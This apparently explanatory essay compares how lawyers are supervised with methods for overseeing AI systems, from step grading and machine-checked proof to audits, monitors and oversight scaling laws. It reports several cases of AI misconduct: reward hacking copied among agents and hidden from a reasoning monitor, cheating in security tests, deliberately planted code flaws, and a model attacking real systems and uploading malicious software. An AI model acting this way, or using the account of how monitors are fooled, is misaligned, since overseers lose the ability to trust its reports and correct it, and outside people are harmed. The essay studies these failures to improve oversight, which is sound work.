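If step 3 ended with 6*x* − 7, the final answer would be 7. Checking only the answer would show that it was wrong, but not why. Someone who graded the steps would need to know only how to multiply out a bracket to find the mistake. Grading steps can also expose a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

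Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human grades for steps in 75,000 solutions and used them to train an AI grader. A version of GPT-4 generated many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the grader picked the one it rated most likely to be correct at every step. Its choice was right 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained only on final answers.

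Those two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, so the comparison is rough. But grading steps also worked better when the researchers trained smaller graders on identical solutions. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference on primary-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to that study's smaller number of graded steps, and their results support that explanation.

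The people grading the steps could see the correct final answers, which an overseer of a more capable system might not have. AI graders also struggle with problems outside those they were trained on. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing AI graders typically failed on mathematics harder than that in two standard problem sets.

The method also requires steps that someone can judge when they occur. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it's often unclear whether a single action by an AI agent was correct, so a grader has to estimate this from the outcome. Legal work has the same problem. A supervisor can check a calculation immediately, but she may not know until after the trial whether it was wise to question a particular witness.

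The whole may be wrong even if every step is correct. For example, two contract clauses can each be sound but contradict each other.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some problems cross so many fields that no single person can judge the answer. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgements.

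Suppose the AI system assigns each patient to one of four specialties. For each patient, the researchers choose one of the four specialists at random and ask her only whether the case belongs to her field. If she says yes, they have the right answer, and if she says no, they have ruled out one wrong answer.

Now take the cases where the specialist said no. The right answer is one of the other three options, and the specialist's field is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones. A wrong answer from the AI system therefore matches the ruled-out field one time in three. If its answers match in 8% of these cases, its error rate is about three times that, or 24%, and its accuracy is about 76%. With *K* options, and a share *q* of answers that avoid the ruled-out field, the general formula is:

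accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

This estimate needs more judgements than an ordinary one, because it takes 1 + (*K* − 2) ÷ accuracy rejections to match the precision of one full answer. That is about 3.6 in the medical example, but 71 if there are 16 options and the system is right only 20% of the time. When Yin and colleagues tested a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries, rejections alone gave an accuracy of 10.75% with a standard deviation of about 16 points, so the estimate was nearly useless. On medical abstracts, rejections gave 68.8%, much closer to the 70.4% from full answers.

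No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the rejections from known answers, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If 2% of the rejected options in the four-way example were the correct answer, the estimated accuracy would fall from 76% to about 72%, assuming the AI system did equally well on those cases.

The method also requires a complete list of possible answers, each with a specialist who can judge it. Yin and colleagues suggest using it on faulty software, where each engineer could say whether a bug came from her component. But if the fault lies in how two components work together, every engineer might honestly say no.

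The result is an average, like the error rate from a sample. A hospital can use it to see how often the system is wrong, but a doctor usually can't use it to tell whether the system is wrong about a particular patient.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematicians can use a computer program such as Lean to check every step of a proof. Lean accepts a proof written in its formal language only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* gives a small logic example with simple steps. It proves that if A is true, then B implies A, by assuming A, then assuming B, and noting that A is still true. A checker can confirm this without knowing what A and B stand for.

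Programmers can also prove that software has a stated property. This is the strongest kind of mechanical check, because the proof covers every input included in the statement, even rare ones that a sample would probably miss. It also makes no difference whether the author is careless, dishonest or an AI system, as long as the checker works properly.

But someone still has to decide what to prove. Suppose a law firm's software makes payments from its clients' trust account, and an AI system proves that the balance can never fall below zero. Even if the proof is flawless, a client's money could be missing, as it was from Galasso's account while the balance was positive. The firm needs a proof that the balance never falls below the total it owes its clients, and even that proof would be only as reliable as the firm's record of what it owes.

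A supervisor who can't read the formal language could easily approve the wrong statement. She could ask someone who hasn't seen her request to translate the formal statement back into plain English, then compare the translation with her request. This is much easier than following the proof, though she must still understand her own business well enough to notice what is missing.

Lean can't directly check an argument in ordinary language, so *LeanPRM* (2026) describes using Lean's checks of individual steps to train a grader that reads mathematical proofs in plain prose. This is cheaper than paying experts to grade the steps, but the grader only predicts whether a step is correct. A system trained on its grades could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, as the systems trained to convince AI judges did.

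*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* instead proposes checking each step with a simple program based on the kind of output the step should produce. For a step that calculates a filing deadline, such a check could confirm that the output is a date, but not that it is the right one.

### Comprehension audits

If nobody can check all the work, the overseer can at least test whether the people responsible for it understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose doing this at companies that use AI for AI research. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it before telling the people responsible. Those people would then have to explain it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They could use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

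For each important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to answer questions, for example by explaining the design, how the code behaves and why the team made its main choices, but no one has to know everything. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because even experts often can't.

A serious gap in understanding means a failing grade, and the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. The pause also applies if the team doesn't hold the meeting in time, so teams can't avoid a bad grade by delaying. After repeated failures, the whole unit could lose its permission to release anything.

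The auditors choose what to review, which is a clear improvement on the reviews at Kimmel & Silverman, where Katz picked the files her supervisors saw. The short notice also makes it harder to prepare. But random audits are mainly useful for finding widespread problems. If the responsible people don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5% of it, 45 audits have only a 90% chance.

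Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and about 150 hours of staff time, not counting the company's work to train the auditors and give them access. The trial seems affordable for a large AI company, though qualified auditors may be hard to find.

The proposal responds partly to a decline in human review. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code in a large set of open-source AI projects had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. People may be reading less carefully, but AI-assisted code might also contain more routine lines that need no comment.

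No company has tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a trial that found no gaps couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the test was too weak. A team can also pass with a bad design, because the audit doesn't penalise errors of scientific judgement. If staff learned about the code from an AI system's mistaken explanation, they might describe it fluently and be wrong, so the auditors would have to compare the staff's answers with the code.

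### Adjusting caution after each mistake

Audits happen occasionally, but an AI agent may take thousands of actions a day. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) propose Calibrated Collective Oversight, a way for weaker overseers to restrain such an agent as it works.

Before each decision, the agent lists several possible actions, always including a safe fallback such as doing nothing, and scores how useful each one is. The overseers, which can be smaller AI models, also score every action. The more their scores for an action differ from their scores for the fallback, the larger that action's penalty. The system multiplies the penalty by a caution setting, subtracts the result from the action's usefulness score, and picks the action with the highest final score.

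Suppose an action has a usefulness of 1.0 and a penalty of 2, while the fallback has a usefulness of 0.3 and no penalty. If the caution setting is 0.2, the action's total is 0.6, so the agent takes it. If the setting is 0.5, the action's total is zero, so the agent has to use the fallback.

The system adjusts the setting according to results. If the user will tolerate harm in 5% of decisions, the setting rises by 0.285 after a harmful action and falls by 0.015 after a harmless one, at the adjustment speed Overman and Bayati used in their main experiment. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel the effect of one harmful action, which keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below 5%.

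Overman and Bayati prove that this works for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. The proof assumes that the fallback is always harmless, that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from the fallback at least slightly, and that the system learns whether each action caused harm, though this feedback can have some delay and random error. The result holds even if the overseers are poor at spotting danger, because the caution setting then rises until the agent uses the fallback more often.

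In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each of 300 programming problems. Half the time, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the code. The least thorough solution was the fallback.

| Setting | Flawed code accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
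| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets, but the overseers don't seem to have contributed much. Without overseers, a system could use the most thorough solution in a random 9% of cases and the fallback in the rest. It would also accept flawed code about 5% of the time and would solve about 13.5% of the problems, compared with 14.3% for the full method. The overseers were apparently more useful in a text adventure game. With a target of 15%, the agent's rate of ethical violations was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for an unrestrained agent, and it earned about as much.

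The requirement to observe harm is probably the biggest practical obstacle. In the programming experiment, the researchers knew which solutions had hidden flaws because they had requested them. A company might not discover such a flaw for years, and until then the system would count the decision as harmless and become less cautious. If the company noticed only half of the harmful actions, a 5% target could allow a true rate of 10%. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes because it controls an average.

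### What happens as the capability gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how an overseer's chance of success depends on the capability gap. They had AI models play four games in which one side acts as an overseer and the other tries to defeat it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is:

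1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*gap* ÷ 400))

Here the gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. Equal players each win half the time, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about one game in 11.

A model's rating in a game can differ from its general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until general ability reached some minimum, then rise steadily with it, and level off once the player can't do any better. An expected minimum fits the later suggestion by Elasky and colleagues that debate only helps a judge who is already capable enough.

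The researchers then used the fitted ratings to predict the results of nested oversight, in which people use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then trust that model to oversee the next. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step must succeed. If three steps each have an 80% chance of success, the chain has a 51% chance. The table gives the predictions for a general gap of 400 points, using the number of steps that works best for each game.

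| Game | What the overseer must do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate has a much better figure than the other three games, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. None of the four games therefore gives much protection at this gap, and the predicted results get worse as the gap widens.

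The total chance of failure also grows each time people repeat the process. If each new system had an independent 1% chance of permanently escaping control, the chance of still having control would fall to half after about 69 systems.

The exact percentages are weak evidence about real oversight. The researchers tested only single steps and calculated the rest. The overseers were AI models, and their opponents were following instructions to deceive them. In the wargames, another model decided whether the AI system had escaped. The hidden functions in the code were often obvious to people. More capable models won more often because their code worked, not because they hid the functions better.

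The differences between the games are probably more informative. In debate and the wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents did not. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for oversight tasks that show this pattern and also give the overseer an initial advantage. Machine-checked proof is an extreme case, because a more capable author can't persuade a sound checker to accept an invalid step. The author could still persuade a person to ask for a proof of the wrong property.

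## Which lessons from supervising lawyers carry over to AI systems?

Engels and colleagues based their predictions on games between AI models. The legal records describe real supervision, but the subordinates were mostly people, and some of what restrains people doesn't restrain AI systems.

### Will companies supervise AI as closely as employees?

Google DeepMind compared AI systems with employees in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro working inside the company. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument runs roughly as follows:

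1. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.
2. The company will oversee AI at least as well as it oversees employees.
3. To cause severe harm, an AI system would therefore have to be as good at concealment as the most skilled people, and would also need some awareness of its own situation.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of these abilities.

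Six outside reviewers challenged this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They found little more than a short paragraph supporting the first step. As counterexamples, they cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, although nobody had hidden anything, and a 2012 software error that lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But a saboteur could have made the same changes and called them mistakes, so causing great damage may require less skill at concealment than DeepMind assumed.

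The reviewers also doubt the second step. AI systems can work faster than people, run as many copies that share the same flaws, and produce more than anyone can realistically review. Companies also have commercial reasons to let these systems work with less supervision. DeepMind had already listed several of these problems, but said its argument would still hold in the near future.

Reports from other developers support the reviewers on this point. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning they completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. An employer who read so little of a new employee's work would be supervising less closely than the Arizona bar recommends for lawyers.

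The reviewers object that DeepMind assumed good oversight without describing who would review what, or who could stop the system. They don't claim that severe harm is likely. They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment.

### What replaces a licence and a reputation?

A lawyer who deceives her supervisor risks her licence, reputation and income, so her signature gives the supervisor some reason to trust her work. An AI system has none of these to lose. This weakens every practice that relies on a subordinate's word, such as accepting a statement that every citation has been verified. A person who can be penalised for signing falsely still has to sign the work, and she needs evidence other than the model's assurance.

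The rules tell lawyers to watch unlicensed assistants more closely than they watch other lawyers, and this applies well to AI. Checking credentials also remains useful, but the supervisor should look for test results on the specific version of the model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in security exercises. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, so AISI concluded that training methods have a large influence on it.

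Fear of punishment can also make a subordinate hide mistakes, as it did with Katz, and training can have a similar effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. After heavy training with the monitor's verdict as part of the reward, the model still cheated but wrote reasoning that concealed its intention. So developers should probably keep some of their monitoring out of training, so that they can still learn from it.

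Models trained on a supervisor's approval can learn to convince evaluators without becoming more accurate. An associate also learns what a partner likes, but judges, clients and other partners correct some of those lessons. A partner's general impression that a draft is good is therefore weaker evidence when the draft comes from a model trained on many such impressions. Mechanical checks, such as looking up cited cases in a legal database, become more valuable because persuasive writing doesn't affect their results.

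### Speed and shared flaws

Anthony Galasso took about two and a half years to move the Barons' money in roughly 90 transfers. A partner who read genuine bank statements each month could have stopped him early. An AI system with the same access could make 90 transfers in minutes, so a monthly review would come too late. Knight Capital's faulty software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes. Supervisors of fast systems need to limit in advance what those systems can do, or require a person's approval before any step that is hard to reverse.

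Firms also protect clients' money by dividing duties, so that the person who makes payments does not keep the books. This division protects clients less if two copies of the same model do both jobs, since both may miss the same problem. Barrett and colleagues add that copies that each have limited permissions might together have access to almost the whole network. They also warn that AI may write the code for the monitors that later oversee AI. The partners at Anthony Galasso's law firm similarly relied on false bank statements that Galasso, their bookkeeper, had supplied.

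One advantage of shared flaws is that they make a track record more informative for an AI system than for a group of employees, as long as neither the model nor the type of work changes. Kimmel and Silverman pointed out that their other lawyers coped with the firm's procedures, but this showed very little about Katz. If 50 copies of a model handle similar cases well, that is much better evidence about the fifty-first. An error in one copy's work also shows the supervisor what to look for in the work of the others.

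### Copying a teammate's cheat

AI agents can also become less reliable by reading each other's work. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct program failed. The agents were instructed not to use special tricks to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete a task. An agent counted as cheating if it used such a trick to pass the faulty test, for example by making its program return the wrong answer the test expected.

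In the team experiments, agents could see a record of teammates' programs. The record usually labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. The table gives results from several experiments with an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
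| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. The AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. That is far below 94%, though still about five times the rate for agents working alone. Vaid suggests that other agents can learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat. The automatic check also rejected honest programs because they failed the faulty test, so agents could not use its labels to tell a forbidden program from a correct one.

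Agents also began cheating without an example to copy. In new teams, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that work passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, even though the instructions still prohibited cheating.

Vaid compares the results to research on social norms, which finds that people are less likely to follow a rule after seeing others break it with approval. Something like this happened at Butler Snow, where the written policy required lawyers to verify AI research but Cranford habitually didn't check citations from his seniors. Rejection may not stop copying among lawyers either. In *Cassata*, Kiousenterlis took much of her brief from one whose fake cases a judge had already criticised, apparently unaware of the criticism. A firm that keeps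 old briefs for reuse should therefore remove the bad ones or mark them clearly. Vaid recommends testing whether removing rejected cheats from a shared record would help AI teams.

Other agents' warnings helped most when they came early. When the record did not label the cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated when no one warned them, compared with 18 of 84 when an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Junior lawyers should have a way to report problems, a practice from the comments to Rule 5.1. This practice is more important for AI teams, where agents' reports need to reach the supervisor before she approves the work.

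The results may not apply to every model or task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem spread from 11% to 30% over three more rounds when nobody posted warnings, but no agent cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest work could never pass the test. Legal research seldom has a test like that, though a quota that nobody can meet honestly might have a similar effect.

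### Re-running the subordinate

A disciplinary board has to infer a lawyer's motives from emails and testimony. It can't find out whether Kaczmarek would have sent the worksheets if Verner had written a clearer instruction. With an AI system, researchers can go back to the moment of a decision, change one piece of evidence and run the system again.

Anthropic did this after its models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers changed the evidence to make this less plausible, the model still attacked. It stopped only when they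 gave it unambiguous proof that the internet was real. So its belief in a simulation, if it had one, doesn't fully explain the attack.

Re-running can also show that a good result was luck. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real, but it continued the attack in most re-runs. A supervisor who saw only the original attempt would have trusted the model too much.

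A single clean test is also weak evidence. In AISI's own security tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, one run has a 79% chance of showing no problem, but ten runs have about a 10% chance of showing none. Being able to repeat the test is an advantage over a trial period for a new lawyer, because a firm can't hire the same associate ten times.

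### Testing in advance

Testers still have to think of the right situations. Anthropic says its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, partly because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took these actions only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so it's hard to say what they would do outside a test.

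In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed sabotage. This test is more useful than an interview because it resembles the job, but a model might behave differently if it can tell that the job isn't real.

Asking a model what it would do is even less reliable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of a July incident in which the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Mythos 5 often attacked even in simulations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Similarly, Reeves knew his firm's rules on AI and used ChatGPT anyway.

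Developers can test the supervisors too. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to direct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether the company's oversight catches it. The company would then know the total number of errors, which legal records don't show, and could count how many its checks caught.

### Complete logs

Katz's supervisors saw only the files she chose to bring them. A complete log of an AI system's actions removes that choice, but it helps only if somebody reads it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group of transcripts that included a January 2026 incident, which it discovered in August. It then searched about 481 million. Software selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found no other incident as severe. No law firm could review its employees' work on that scale. However, Claude may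 overlook some of the faults it shares with the models it reviewed.

Reviewers also have to be careful about which part of the log they trust. Anthropic found that monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team discovered the July problem from unusual data transfers out of its systems. Records of those transfers, like statements sent directly by a bank, did not depend on the subordinate's explanation.

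Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in these and similar incidents at other companies (*AI agents went rogue again*). Better logs alone would not have fixed that.

### What does the overseer need?

Someone has to be able to use the logs and tests. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for effective oversight, developed at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It builds on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024), which holds that an overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, sufficient understanding, self-control and suitable intentions. For a supervising lawyer, the main conditions are access, time, authority and motive.

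| Condition | What the overseer needs | Who lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Information she can obtain, notice and interpret | Naros, who could not tell when someone else had signed |
| Time | Enough time to review the work and act before harm occurs | Senior lawyers at Kimmel & Silverman with 1,000 or more cases each |
| Authority | The power and skill to stop or correct the work | Cranford, whose supervisors supplied the citations |
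| Motive | A reason to look for errors and report them | Daugerdas's partners, who shared in his fees |

Complete logs give an overseer better access to an AI system's work but make her shortage of time worse. She can seem to have more authority over the system than over a profitable partner, because it can't resign or take clients with it. But she has little real authority if her employer expects her to approve everything. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who did not have a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a drone crash than people who did.

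An overseer with no stake in the AI system's success can still lack the motive to check its work carefully. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. They also describe an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for the result but cannot prevent harm. A firm that gives one lawyer 500 memos to approve by Friday would fit this description, even if its policy requires careful review.

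Adding a second overseer may not help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that two overseers might each leave the work to the other, as Verner, Foster and Kaczmarek did with Ballou's file. They also tried the framework on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them find unclear roles, but they did not measure whether overseers who use it catch more errors.

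Firms could also run short of skilled supervisors. Junior lawyers learn partly by drafting work that a senior lawyer corrects, and some later become supervisors themselves. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding faults in code. If the same is true of legal research, firms may need junior lawyers to do some work without AI, even when AI would be faster.

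### Where should an expert spend her time?

An overseer with too little time has to choose what to read. In an example with invented figures, an AI system writes 500 legal memos, 25 of which contain one serious error each. An assistant looks up every citation and finds ten errors. The other 15 are errors of reasoning or omission that only an expert can recognise. The expert has time to read 40 memos and catches 80% of the errors in them.

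If she picks the 40 at random, she reads 8% of the memos and can expect to see 8% of the 15 errors, or 1.2. She catches 80% of those, so she finds about one more error.

Suppose she can rank the memos by risk. She might put a memo near the top if the law has recently changed, or if the system gives a different answer when she runs it again. If the top 40 contain 60% of the remaining errors, she reads nine of them and catches about seven. The two checks together find 17 of the 25 errors, compared with 11 under random selection, for the same amount of reading.

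But she can't tell from the top 40 how good the ranking is. Suppose 45 errors remained after the citation check and the ranking put only 20% of them in the top 40. The top 40 would again contain nine errors, and she would catch about seven. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study had the same problem.

To test the ranking, she could read the top 30 memos and ten chosen at random from the other 470, instead of the top 40. If the errors are spread evenly through the top 40, she would find between five and six errors per batch instead of about seven. Ten random memos are too few to show much, but over ten similar batches she would read 100. She should find one or two errors in those 100 if the ranking works as well as she thinks, and six or seven if it misses most of the errors, as in the second case.

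Bodkin and colleagues likewise recommend choosing some of their comprehension audits at random, and using signs of risk to find rarer failures. Random selection also helps if the developer trains the AI system on the expert's corrections. Otherwise, the system may stop making errors in the kinds of memos she reads but keep making them in the kinds she never opens. The system can't learn which memos will escape review if any of them might be chosen.
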